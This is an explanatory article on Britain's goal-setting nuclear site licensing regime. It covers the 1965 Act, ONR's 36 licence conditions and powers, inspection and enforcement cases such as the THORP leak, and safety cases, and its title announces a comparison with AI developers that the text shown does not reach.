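# Goal-setting licence conditions and periodic safety review in British nuclear regulation, and their fit for AI developers

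## How Britain came to regulate nuclear sites by licence

In Great Britain a company needs a nuclear site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an independent public body, before it may install or run a nuclear reactor. The same rule covers most fuel factories, reprocessing plants and large stores of radioactive material. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence. Most of them state what the company (the "licensee") must achieve and leave it to work out how, but it must justify its choices. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), a panel the government set up to examine the system, counted 36 licensed sites, including working power stations, submarine yards and a health-care company's plant at Amersham.

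### A hazard that outlasts shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay, even after control rods have shut the reactor down. Just after shutdown, the fuel still produces around 6 per cent of the reactor's full power. A day later it produces about 0.4 per cent, which in a large power station is more than ten megawatts. If cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive iodine and caesium. This happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The three running reactors shut down as designed when an earthquake struck, but a tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling, and all three cores melted.

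Some accidents at nuclear sites do not involve a reactor. A chain reaction can start if enough plutonium or enriched uranium collects in a vessel of the wrong shape, and old tanks and ponds can leak. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, and plutonium-239 takes about 24,000. A site can therefore stay dangerous for decades after it stops earning money, and somebody has to remain legally responsible for it throughout.

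### From the Windscale fire to the 1965 Act

In October 1957 workers at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, found uranium fuel burning inside one of the two reactors that made plutonium for British weapons. They put the fire out with water, but radioactive iodine had already gone up the chimney and settled on pasture, and the government stopped the sale of milk from some 500 square kilometres of farmland. The reactor belonged to the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a state body that designed, ran and regulated its own plants. Sir William Penney, who led the inquiry into the fire, sat on the Authority's board.

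Meanwhile, electricity boards had also begun to build nuclear power stations. *Building our nuclear nation* (UK government, 2026) puts the programme they were part of at 21 reactors in just under a decade. Parliament responded to both developments with the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959. For the first time, operators needed a licence from a minister and had to carry cover for damage to third parties. A specialist inspectorate advised the minister on whether to grant each licence. The Act exempted the Authority, so Windscale's production plants came under licence only in 1971, when a new company, British Nuclear Fuels, took them over.

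The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 brought licensing and a tougher liability scheme into one statute, which is still the foundation of the regime. As the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains, the Act bans anyone from using a site for a reactor, or for any other kind of installation that ministers prescribe, without a licence. It also requires a separate permit for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. It makes the operator strictly liable for nuclear damage, so a victim need not prove fault, and claims can now be made up to 30 years after the event. Ministers can add to the list of installations by regulation, and they intend to do so for underground waste disposal.

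### Robens and the general duty

The next change came from outside the nuclear industry. In 1970 the government asked Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to lead a committee on safety at work in general. His 1972 report described nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them, and argued that there was simply too much law. Detailed rules lagged behind technology. Worse, they led managers and workers to regard safety as the inspector's job, when no inspectorate could be large enough to watch every workplace. Robens placed the primary responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them", since they know the work and can change it. He wanted a single Act that set broad duties, supported by codes of practice and enforced by one authority.

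One objection to Robens's approach is that an organisation that creates a risk may know it best and still neglect it, as the Coal Board did while he was its chairman. In 1966 one of the Board's waste tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. The tribunal that investigated found that the Board had no policy on tips.

Parliament adopted most of the scheme in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires every employer to reduce risks to its workers, and to anyone else its activities affect, so far as is reasonably practicable. The nuclear inspectorate moved into the new Health and Safety Executive the following year. Parliament kept nuclear licensing alongside the general duty. The British system is therefore not self-regulation, because nuclear operators must get permission before they act as well as manage their own risks.

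The Energy Act 2013 changed the regulator more than the rules. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had existed since 2011 as an agency within the Health and Safety Executive. The Act made it a statutory corporation from 2014, with five purposes: nuclear safety, general health and safety on nuclear sites, security, safeguards (accounting for nuclear material to prevent its diversion to weapons) and the transport of radioactive material. ONR employs more than 600 people and recovers the cost of licensing work from applicants and licensees.

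### Goals and prescriptions

Regulation is *goal-setting* when the rule states the outcome and leaves the regulated company to choose and justify the means, and *prescriptive* when the rule states the means. For example, the long-standing US rule on control-room staffing requires a plant with one reactor running to have at least two licensed senior operators and two licensed operators on each shift. The corresponding British condition requires the licensee to maintain adequate human and financial resources for safe operation, but gives no number. The licensee has to work out how many people its plant needs in normal running and in an emergency, and defend its answer.

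The American rule is easier to check, and an operator knows in advance whether it complies. But it fits the kind of plant its drafters had in mind, whereas the British condition can apply unchanged to a power station and to a plant making medical isotopes. The British approach also leads to more argument over what "adequate" means and relies more on inspectors who can judge the answer. The Taskforce grouped Canada with Britain as goal-setting, and put the United States and France in the other group. These are tendencies, since ONR describes only "most" of its conditions as goal-setting.

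### Who can hold a licence, and for how long

Under the 1965 Act, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can license only a body corporate, in practice a company, and only for a defined site and listed installations. An applicant that is refused has no statutory right of appeal, though it can ask a court to review how ONR reached the decision. The holder cannot transfer the licence, so when a site changes hands the new operator must apply for its own. ONR expects the new operator to keep most of the existing staff at first and perhaps to shadow the outgoing operator. ONR then revokes the old licence when the new one takes effect, so that the site is never without a responsible company. Licensees must report any change of 5 per cent or more in their ownership or control within ten days of learning of it.

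The licence has no expiry date. It can run from construction to the end of clean-up, and ONR may vary or revoke any condition during that time. Even if the licence is revoked, the company's "period of responsibility", during which the liability scheme applies, usually continues until ONR confirms in writing that nothing on the site poses a danger from ionising radiation. An indefinite licence has no renewal date to force a fresh look at the whole plant, so licence condition 15 requires periodic reviews instead.

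Several duties would still apply if ONR removed all 36 licence conditions. The general duty of the 1974 Act is the broadest. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 limit radiation doses to workers and the public, and other regulations cover emergency planning, security and safeguards.

### Which documents bind

Statute and the regulations made under it rank highest. Licence conditions come next. Section 4 of the 1965 Act requires ONR to attach those it considers "necessary or desirable" for safety, and breaching one is an offence. Below them are the licensee's *arrangements*, its own written procedures for meeting each condition. The conditions require the licensee to carry out these arrangements, and once ONR has formally approved an arrangement, the licensee needs fresh approval to change it.

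ONR's own guidance is not part of this chain. Its Safety Assessment Principles, and the more detailed technical guides beneath them, are advice to inspectors on how to judge what a licensee submits. If a licensee's maintenance schedule requires a monthly test of the back-up generators, skipping the test can breach a licence condition, even though no Act mentions generators. But the licensee may depart from an ONR guide on generators if it can show that its own solution meets the legal duty.

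In practice, ONR's guidance to inspectors can work like a set of binding rules, because a company that wants a quick decision has a strong incentive to follow it to the letter. The UK government gives the example of a target in the guidance of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, compared with an average of 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The target is not a legal limit, but ministers argue that it has led regulators to demand costly improvements with no benefit to health. They want guidance to be "a flexible tool, not a checklist". ONR consulted on a revision of the Principles between July and September 2026 and planned to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for* (2026).

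### The Nuclear Regulatory Review of 2025

That complaint about guidance came out of a wider inquiry by the Taskforce, which the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, set up in early 2025 under John Fingleton, an economist who had once run the Office of Fair Trading. The other members were Sue Ion, Andrew Sherry, Mustafa Latif-Aramesh and Mark Bassett (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2025). Their interim report, in August, found the system generally effective in securing safety but slow, costly and complex. The final report followed in November with 47 recommendations, including shorter safety cases and a less cautious approach to small risks.

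Four of the recommendations would change the institutions. ONR would gain the power to weigh economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. It would merge with the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees military nuclear work. It would immediately become the lead regulator on projects that involve several agencies. A new Commission for Nuclear Regulation would sit above the existing regulators.

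The case for the Commission is that nuclear regulation is fragmented. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a civil project may face six regulators and a defence project eight, with nobody in charge of settling their disagreements. The Review proposed a Commission of five full-time members, chaired by ONR's chief nuclear inspector, which would hold the existing regulators' powers in parallel and sign off the most substantial decisions. The government describes a narrower role, resolving matters on which individual regulators cannot agree. Only the Review's version would clearly put a second decision-maker over ONR in licensing. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), 39 Essex Chambers judged it unclear how far the Commission would take over ONR's functions.

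The government accepted the recommendations in principle at the November 2025 Budget. On 13 March 2026 it published its full response and promised to carry out all 47 by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. But the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* gives summer 2028 as the target for the Commission to be fully operational.

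Sophie Bolt, general secretary of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, opposed the reforms in May, arguing that accidents such as Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima explain why the rules exist and that cutting them will make the industry more dangerous (Salisbury CND, *Sophie Bolt (CND)*, 2026). Ministers reply that the reforms remove process without reducing protection. Neither side can yet point to results, because Parliament has not enacted the central reforms. The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but in June the energy minister, Michael Shanks, said only that it would come "when Parliamentary time allows" (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Power*, 2026). The Commission was still a proposal in September, when ONR sent its reform plans to a new Chancellor, John Healey (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026).

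Changes that need no legislation have moved faster. ONR has acted as lead regulator since March and has issued new guidance on safety cases. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and that the promised clarification of risk definitions was among the items more than 90 days late. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) describes the same ten as "implemented", which overstates the finding. As of late November, the government was still aiming for the end of 2027. Until a Bill passes, ONR continues to license sites under the 1965 Act.

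## The 36 standard licence conditions and the regulator's powers under them

ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out, in 24 pages, the conditions that ONR attaches to each licence. Inspectors refer to them by number, so licence condition 22, on changes to existing plant, is "LC22". Their subjects range from the site's boundary fence to its dismantling, but none specifies a reactor design, wall thickness or make of pump.

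ONR numbers the conditions in one list without headings. They fall roughly into seven groups.

| What the conditions govern | Conditions | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| The site, its boundary and its records | LC1–3, 6, 16 | Keep unauthorised people out |
| Nuclear material and waste | LC4, 5, 32–34 | Prevent leaks, and detect any that occur |
| Incidents, emergencies and radiation doses | LC7, 8, 11, 18 | Rehearse the emergency plan |
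| People and organisation | LC9, 10, 12, 13, 17, 26, 36 | Train staff whose work affects safety |
| Safety cases and the limits they set | LC14, 15, 23 | Operate within those limits |
| Changes to plant, from construction to dismantling | LC19–22, 35 | Justify a modification before making it |
| Running, maintaining and shutting down plant | LC24, 25, 27–31 | Test equipment on schedule |

### The recurring formula

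Twenty-one of the conditions share the same three-part core, and LC10, on training, consists only of that core. The licensee must "make and implement adequate arrangements" to train everyone on the site who is responsible for operations that may affect safety. If ONR specifies any part of those arrangements, the licensee must submit that part for approval. The licensee may not alter an approved part unless ONR approves the alteration.

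Inspectors look for two ways a licensee can break the first of these rules. It may have made adequate arrangements but not implemented them, for example if its managers ignore an excellent training manual, or it may have implemented inadequate arrangements, for example by following a poor manual to the letter.

ONR decides whether a licensee's arrangements need its approval. If ONR specifies nothing, the licensee writes, uses and revises its arrangements without asking anyone. *LC 23* (2024), ONR's guide for inspectors on the operating limits condition, describes the text of an approved document as "frozen". Freezing gives ONR firm control, but a licensee that finds a better way to do the job has to wait for permission to adopt it. ONR therefore has good reason to approve only the parts that matter most.

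Many conditions add specific requirements to the core. LC11, on emergencies, requires rehearsals and consultation with any local authority whose help the plan relies on. LC28 requires the licensee to have a written maintenance schedule for each plant, keep to its intervals and use qualified people.

### Six formal powers

The conditions give ONR six formal powers, which it calls "primary" powers.

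| Power | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Names something that the licensee must then do or submit | LC29: extra tests on a plant, after consulting the licensee |
| Approval | Accepts a document, which the licensee then may not change alone | LC11: the emergency arrangements |
| Consent | Permits a step that the licensee may not otherwise take | LC3: transfer of the site's freehold |
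| Direction | Orders the licensee to do something or to stop | LC31: shutdown of a plant |
| Agreement | Relaxes an existing requirement | LC28: a longer gap between maintenance checks |
| Notification | Gives written notice that triggers a duty | LC21: submission of the safety case for a new plant before it operates |

ONR exercises each power through a written document called a licence instrument. A licensee that fails to comply commits an offence under the 1965 Act (ONR, *Nuclear Safety Permissioning*, 2023).

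The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) often combines its powers to specify and to consent to create a *hold point*, a stage that the licensee may not pass without permission. During construction of a power station, for example, ONR can specify under LC19 that the licensee may not begin a given stage without written consent. ONR typically sets hold points before the first structural concrete is poured for a safety-related building, before nuclear fuel arrives and before a reactor first sustains a chain reaction. Wet concrete poses no radiological hazard, but ONR sets a hold point before it is poured because a mistake in the foundations may be impossible to correct once the building stands on them.

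### Powers that the licensee gives to ONR

ONR carries out much of its everyday control of projects without using its formal powers. It considers them "inflexible and often unnecessary" for this purpose, because the wording of each condition fixes when ONR can use the power and how it must release a hold point. Instead, licensees write a role for ONR into their own arrangements. A licensee's modification procedure might require ONR's written agreement before any change in the top safety category can start. ONR calls this a *derived* power, because it comes from the licensee's procedure rather than the licence.

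A licensee's arrangements for construction, commissioning, modification, decommissioning and organisational change give ONR derived powers. ONR mostly uses these to issue agreements, which permit an activity to begin. The formal power of the same name instead relaxes a requirement. Arrangements may also let ONR specify, notify or acknowledge something, but they cannot provide for approval, consent or direction, which are formal powers only, according to ONR's *LC22*, an inspection guide of April 2026.

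ONR can also set hold points with less paperwork, through an email or the minutes of a regular meeting. For still smaller matters, it may take a safety submission "for information only", which lets the licensee go ahead under its own procedures. The inspector chooses among these options by weighing the hazard, the complexity and novelty of the work, the safety margins and the licensee's record.

The practice appeals to ONR mainly because it lets ONR match its effort to the risk. The licensee benefits too, because it can update the procedure as circumstances change, after consulting ONR. ONR also hopes that it encourages companies to regulate themselves.

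Derived powers have no statutory basis, and the regulated company writes them itself. But a licensee that ignores a hold point in its own procedure breaches the licence condition that requires it to implement its arrangements. ONR also keeps all its formal powers and can use them if a derived power gives it too little control. A practical drawback is that derived powers differ between licensees, so an inspector who moves to a new site has to learn a new set.

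### Conditions that are not goal-setting

Fourteen conditions impose duties without the "adequate arrangements" formula, and some of them leave the licensee little choice. The clearest case is LC13, which covers the nuclear safety committee, a group of experts that advises the licensee. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operations. At least five members must attend each meeting, including at least one independent member, and the licensee must send ONR a full record within 14 days. ONR must approve the committee's terms of reference and can veto any member.

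The licensee may reject the committee's advice, but it must then tell ONR as soon as practicable and give reasons. This makes it hard for managers to overrule their own experts without the regulator knowing.

One argument for being prescriptive here is that goal-setting relies on somebody inside the company challenging its choices before the regulator sees them, and a company with a weak culture of challenge would probably design a weak committee. ONR tells its inspectors that poor internal challenge and advice have contributed to major accidents.

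LC26 requires any operation that may affect safety to be carried out under the control and supervision of suitably qualified and experienced people whom the licensee has appointed. LC27 forbids the licensee to operate, inspect, maintain or test a plant unless "suitable and sufficient" safety devices are properly connected and in good working order. Neither condition mentions arrangements, although ONR's *LC 26* (2025) notes that a licensee will need some to be sure that it complies.

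These two conditions set a result but leave the means open. Under LC27, the licensee works out in its safety case which devices a plant needs. ONR also does not always read absolute words literally. LC23 requires operations to stay within their limits "at all times", but ONR accepts that for some limits a check once per shift is enough, because constant checking would not be reasonably practicable.

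### A modification from proposal to consent

LC22 shows how the formula, the safety committee and the hold points work together. Under LC22, a "modification" is any alteration to buildings, plant, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs, temporary changes and updates to safety-related software. For example, a power station might want to replace the ageing electronics that start its emergency cooling pumps.

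The licensee's engineers first classify the proposal by its safety significance. They ask what could happen if they designed or fitted the change badly, and they normally assume that no other safety system would limit the consequences. ONR describes four typical categories. Category 1 covers changes that could cause a significant hazard beyond the site, such as a dose above 5 millisieverts, which is about what the average person in Britain receives from all sources in two years. Category 2 changes could cause a significant hazard on the site but only a low one outside it. Category 3 changes could have minor consequences at most, and Category 4 changes could not affect nuclear safety even if they went wrong. The emergency pumps keep the fuel from melting, so the new electronics belong in Category 1.

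Next, the engineers divide the job into stages. They might test the new equipment in a workshop, fit it to one pump while the others remain available, and then convert the rest. They also write an overall proposal covering the combined effect of the stages. Inspectors check that a licensee has not split one Category 1 job into several smaller jobs in lower categories.

The licensee then prepares documents to justify the change. These must cover its effects on other equipment and on the plant's operators, and any hazards during installation. Independent reviewers examine the justification, and the nuclear safety committee considers it, before the licensee formally submits it to ONR. If time is short, ONR may look at a mature draft, but it withholds comments because early feedback could undermine the licensee's own checks. ONR usually advises licensees to allow about three months for its decision.

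In this example, ONR has specified under LC22 that fitting may not begin without its consent. Specialist inspectors assess the justification and may visit to see whether the staff and the plant are ready. ONR sets out its reasons in a project assessment report. If it is satisfied, it issues the consent and the licensee can start work. If something goes wrong, ONR can direct the licensee to halt, and the licensee will need another consent to resume.

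Once the new electronics are working, the licensee still has to update its drawings, operating limits, written instructions, maintenance schedule and training before it closes the modification. Inspectors regard a backlog of modifications that are finished but not closed as a possible sign of wider problems in training or management.

ONR could use a derived agreement in place of the formal consent if the power station's own procedure provides for it. A Category 3 change would not normally go to ONR at all. The licensee chooses the category itself, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to choose one that is too low. To counter this, ONR samples lower-category changes and asks licensees for procedures that let it call in any proposal that worries it.

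### Restart, ordered shutdown and reorganisation

Inspectors and engineers can examine some parts of a reactor only when it is shut down. LC30 therefore requires the licensee to shut a plant down whenever its maintenance schedule calls for such work. ONR can agree to a longer operating period. It can also specify that the plant may not restart without its consent, which gives it a regular chance to ask what the examinations found. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors have typically stopped for this purpose about every three years.

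Under LC31, ONR can direct the licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site within a period that ONR chooses, and the licensee may not restart it without ONR's consent. The condition does not require ONR to prove a breach or establish any other grounds first, although a court could still review an unreasonable order. Other conditions give ONR narrower powers. It can halt construction under LC19, and it can order decommissioning to begin or halt under LC35.

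LC36 applies similar controls to the company itself. The licensee must keep enough staff and money for safe operation, and must control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. If it wants to merge two maintenance teams or hand design work to a contractor, for example, it has to classify the change by safety significance and justify it in writing. ONR can direct the licensee to halt such a change, as it can with a change to equipment such as a new pump.

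Industry guidance follows the same pattern. The Nuclear Institute's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) describes how a company should assess the risks of a change, justify it, categorise it and set hold points. The guidance treats a reorganisation like an engineering job because a safety case relies on people as well as equipment. If the only two engineers who understand a protection system leave, the plant may be less safe even though its equipment has not changed.

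### Inspection

Every licensed site has a nominated site inspector, who coordinates ONR's work there and is its main contact with the licensee. Specialists in fields such as mechanical engineering and control systems join for particular visits. ONR's *General inspection guide* sets no minimum frequency for compliance inspections. Most last half a day to a few days. ONR usually announces them so the right staff and records are available, but it may arrive without warning.

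Some inspections test compliance with a single condition. Others check one system, such as the emergency cooling water, against several conditions. In these, the team checks whether the operators are properly trained (LC10), keep within the operating limits (LC23) and have good enough written instructions (LC24). It also checks whether the safety devices work (LC27), whether engineers have maintained them (LC28) and, if leaks are possible, the containment (LC34). The team is testing whether the system can perform as claimed in the safety case. It does not set out to challenge the safety case, but it will tell the licensee if it comes across a flaw.

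Inspectors then give a rating:

- **Green** means that the site generally meets good practice, with minor shortfalls at most. ONR takes no formal action.
- **Amber** means a significant shortfall, such as a systematic failure to follow the site's own arrangements. ONR seeks improvement and tracks the matter until the licensee has dealt with it.
- **Red** means a serious failure, such as the loss of a principal barrier that the safety case relies on. ONR demands improvement, considers enforcement and plans a follow-up inspection.

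ONR expects most companies to earn mainly Green ratings. It publishes summaries of its inspections, except those on security.

### Attention levels and Hartlepool

Once a year ONR decides whether each site needs routine (level 3), enhanced (level 2) or significantly enhanced (level 1) attention. Site inspectors begin drafting their assessments in October, senior staff compare them across sites for consistency, and licensees hear the result by the end of March.

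For nuclear safety, inspectors consider the site's performance, its control of hazards, and its leadership and culture. They look at evidence such as incidents, overdue improvements and the state of the safety case. Under ONR's *Framework for the assignment of regulatory attention levels*, which took its present form in August 2026, they assign a level by judgement rather than by formula, drawing on what they have learned about the site during the year. They may rate a topic as routine if they have collected no evidence on it. This rule is open to question, because a routine rating can mean that nobody looked at the topic.

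A site may move to level 1 if it has failed for a long time to deal with known problems despite enhanced attention. EDF's Hartlepool power station, whose two advanced gas-cooled reactors began generating in 1983, followed roughly this path. ONR put the station under enhanced attention in April 2025, for reasons including conventional health and safety and the number of incidents. According to ONR's *Nuclear site moved into enhanced regulatory attention* (2025), the move was unrelated to EDF's decision to run the station for longer.

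In March 2026 ONR raised the level again, to significantly enhanced. ONR's *Nuclear site moved into significantly-enhanced regulatory attention* (2026) gives similar reasons and adds EDF's delivery of improvements it had already agreed to make. ONR said the station remained safe to operate, but that it now took more effort to be confident of that.

Although ONR was giving the station more attention, it suspended the formal safety inspections planned until July so that the station could concentrate on its improvement plan and on returning plant to service (ONR, 2026, site report for January to March). It sent a second experienced inspector to support the first, and both spent their time watching meetings, decisions and managers at work. ONR also called the station's senior managers to a "holding to account" meeting. It issued no enforcement notices or letters during the quarter.

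The inspections that did take place had mixed results. ONR found that the station could not fully carry out its emergency arrangements under LC11, and rated that inspection Amber. Another team examined the seawater cooling systems and found no major shortfall. ONR (2026) left that inspection unrated, again to let the station concentrate on its priorities.

The argument for this approach is that each formal inspection takes up the time of the managers who have to put things right. However, it leaves local residents with fewer ratings to read when they have most reason to want them, and they must rely on ONR's assurance that its inspectors are still seeing enough.

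### Enforcement

When inspectors find a breach, they use ONR's Enforcement Management Model (EMM) to choose a response. They first establish a baseline level of enforcement, then adjust it for factors such as the company's record. The mildest response is advice, followed by enforcement letters and then improvement notices, which set a deadline for fixing a fault. A prohibition notice stops an activity, and the most serious cases go to court. Most matters are resolved with much milder measures than prosecution. In March 2026, for example, ONR announced that EDF had complied with an improvement notice about electrical safety at Hunterston B in Scotland.

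The licensee cannot escape liability for a breach by blaming a contractor or tenant. ONR explains that if a contractor commits the breach, section 4(6) of the 1965 Act makes both the licensee and the contractor guilty. The licensee therefore has a strong reason to supervise everyone who works on its site.

### The THORP leak

The best-known prosecution under the conditions followed a leak at Sellafield. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) dissolved used reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 staff sent a camera into a sealed concrete cell and found about 83,000 litres of the solution on the floor. It contained about 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium. A pipe had broken where it joined a tank that hung from rods so that operators could weigh its contents. The tank's movement had gradually fatigued the metal.

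The Health and Safety Executive, which regulated nuclear sites at the time, concluded that liquid had probably begun to escape by August 2004, about eight months before anyone noticed. Samples from the cell had contained uranium, and an instrument that should have revealed liquid on the floor was not working properly, but staff did not act on these signs. The cell's stainless steel lining held the liquid, so none escaped to the environment and the leak injured nobody.

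The operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, pleaded guilty to breaching three conditions. It had not followed its written operating instructions (LC24), had run the plant without safety equipment in good working order (LC27), and had failed to contain radioactive material (LC34). In October 2006 Carlisle Crown Court fined it £500,000 and ordered it to pay about £68,000 in costs. The plant did not restart until 2007, and the lost business probably cost far more than the fine.

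The case shows that breaching the conditions can lead to a criminal conviction even when nobody was harmed. It also shows that the conditions achieve little if people stop paying attention. The plant had instructions, instruments and a second barrier, but for eight months only the barrier worked, and the regulator's inspectors did not discover the leak either.

### Is "adequate" too vague to enforce?

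Critics of goal-setting rules can point out that none of the three THORP charges tested the "adequate arrangements" formula. LC27 and LC34 do not contain it. LC24 does, but the charge under it concerned a separate duty to follow written instructions. Prosecutors did not have to prove that a procedure was inadequate, and because the company pleaded guilty, nobody argued about the standard. A company charged under LC10 or LC22 could argue that "adequate" gave it no fair warning of what the law required.

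British courts have been unsympathetic to arguments of this kind. In *R v Chargot* (2008), which followed a fatal dumper truck accident, the defendants argued that prosecutors had to identify exactly what they had done wrong. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that the general duties in the 1974 Act require a result. Once prosecutors prove that an employer exposed people to a material risk, the employer has to show that it did everything reasonably practicable to avoid it. In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal rejected two doctors' argument that the offence of gross negligence manslaughter was too uncertain to be fair, holding that the law needs sufficient rather than absolute certainty. Neither case concerned a nuclear licence, but both suggest that a court would be willing to decide what "adequate" means on the facts.

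The word is also less open in practice than it looks. ONR says a goal-based duty usually rests on a test of reasonableness. Inspectors apply that test by comparing a site with relevant good practice, which means the standards that ONR accepts as meeting the law. For operating limits, ONR treats "good practice" as adequate for compliance and "best practice" as more than adequate. Licensees can read the same guides as inspectors, so they have a fair idea of what ONR will expect.

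The licensee's own documents remove much of the remaining doubt. If a maintenance schedule requires a monthly generator test, for instance, an inspector can tell that the licensee has skipped one without debating what "adequate" means. Disputes are more likely over new kinds of plant, where there is little established practice and the licensee and ONR may disagree in good faith about what is good enough.

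A company can appeal to an employment tribunal against an improvement or prohibition notice. A case from the offshore oil industry, under the 1974 Act, shows that the tribunal does not have to defer to the inspector. In 2013 an inspector decided that corroded stairways on a Chevron installation in the North Sea were dangerous, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron had the metal tested, and it proved strong enough. The tribunal cancelled the notice, and in 2018 the Supreme Court confirmed that the tribunal could rely on test results that did not exist when the inspector made the decision.

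## The safety case that the licensee writes and owns

Inspectors test whether a cooling system works by comparing it with what the licensee claims about it in the *safety case*. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide inspectors have used since June 2026, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. The term covers both all the documents that make up the argument and any part of them that the licensee submits to ONR.

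Three licence conditions (LCs) deal directly with safety cases. LC14 requires the licensee to make and implement adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design through to decommissioning. LC23 requires the licensee to have an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and the case must identify the limits within which the operation has to stay. A licensee with an excellent procedure for writing safety cases would still breach LC23 if it had no adequate case for one of its fuel stores. LC15 requires the licensee to review its cases periodically.

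A power station's safety case is too large for one document. The top document is usually an overall safety report, which describes the plant, its main hazards and the principal claims, and should make sense to somebody who reads nothing else. Reports on particular buildings and systems sit below it, and the calculations, test results and training records sit below those. Other cases are small. If a licensed site does the kind of radiation work that hospitals also do, and nuclear safety does not depend on it, the ordinary risk assessment under the Ionising Radiations Regulations is usually enough.

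### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR expects a reader to be able to follow a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion about safety, the evidence is the body of facts behind it, and the argument explains why those facts support the claim. Some companies draw the trail as a diagram and others write it out, and inspectors may not insist on either.

This structure goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work in the 1950s. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) explains that most safety arguments are inductive, so the evidence makes the claim probable but doesn't prove it. A competent safety case can therefore be wrong.

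ONR gives the example of a claim that the fuel will stay intact, and so contain its radioactive material, in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. In most power reactors, uranium fuel pellets are stacked inside metal tubes called cladding. Engineers might split this into smaller claims: the cladding will not overheat, gas building up inside will not burst it, and it will not corrode through.

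In a water-cooled reactor, for example, water carries heat away from the cladding very well until the heat flowing through each square centimetre of metal reaches a threshold called the critical heat flux. Beyond that, a layer of steam forms over the surface and insulates it, and the temperature of the metal can jump within seconds. The licensee argues that even the hottest part of the hottest fuel rod stays below the threshold by a margin.

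The evidence would typically start with laboratory tests in which researchers electrically heat bundles of dummy rods until steam covers them. Computer models then predict the heat flow throughout the real core, and validation reports compare the models' predictions with the tests. Examinations of used fuel from similar reactors give an independent check. If the validation reports cover only an older fuel design, the argument has a gap, however good the calculations are.

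### Fault analysis

The cladding claim also covers faults, so the licensee has to work out which faults could occur and what each would do. It does this in three ways.

*Design basis analysis* covers faults that the plant must survive, such as the failure of a coolant pump. For each fault, engineers calculate whether the safety systems would bring the plant to a safe and stable state. They make pessimistic assumptions, including that the fault occurs when the plant is at the edge of its permitted range. The results therefore hold only if operators keep the plant within that range.

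In *probabilistic safety analysis*, engineers estimate how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100 years and the system protecting against it fails once in 10,000 demands. An unprotected fault should then occur about once in a million years. But multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the failures are independent, and a flood might both cause the fault and disable the protection. Probabilistic safety analysis helps licensees decide how often to test a pump and how long it may be out of service. ONR warns inspectors about licensees that use the analysis to justify doing nothing, without admitting how uncertain the numbers are.

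*Severe accident analysis* assumes that protection has failed and the fuel may be melting. Engineers study how the accident would develop and what could still limit the release of radioactive material. They use the results to plan emergency equipment and procedures.

### Operating rules, instructions and maintenance

An *operating rule* is a limit or condition that the safety case shows to be necessary. No control-room instrument displays the critical heat flux at the cladding surface, so ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* advises inspectors to look for rules set in quantities that operators can measure, such as a minimum coolant pressure and a maximum coolant temperature. The limits must also allow for instruments that drift or respond slowly, because otherwise the plant could breach a limit while the reading still looked safe.

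The rule sets the temperature limits. A separate operating instruction, under LC24, explains how to check the temperature and what to do if it rises. The maintenance schedule, under LC28, requires technicians to recalibrate the temperature sensors at set intervals, because the analysis assumed a certain accuracy. ONR calls the link between the safety case and its operating rules the "golden thread". A technician should be able to trace the need to recalibrate a sensor back to the claim about the cladding.

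Good rules leave room for mistakes. ONR gives the example of a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Analysis shows that four canisters of plutonium can be in the box without starting a chain reaction, but nobody can show that five would be safe. If the work never needs more than one canister, the everyday rule should be one. Safety measures should prevent more than two from being inside, and four is the final safety limit. A worker who brings in a second canister has broken a rule, but the box is still two canisters below the safety limit.

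British power stations have generally adopted *technical specifications*, a more flexible American format that arrived with the Sizewell B reactor. If a station normally needs all four of its emergency feed pumps, for instance, the specifications might let it run with three for 24 hours while staff maintain the fourth. They might let it run with two for a shorter time before requiring a controlled shutdown. An immediate shutdown is not always the safest response, because it disturbs the plant and adds to the operators' workload. This flexibility makes the rules more complicated, and operators may need expert help to interpret them in unforeseen situations.

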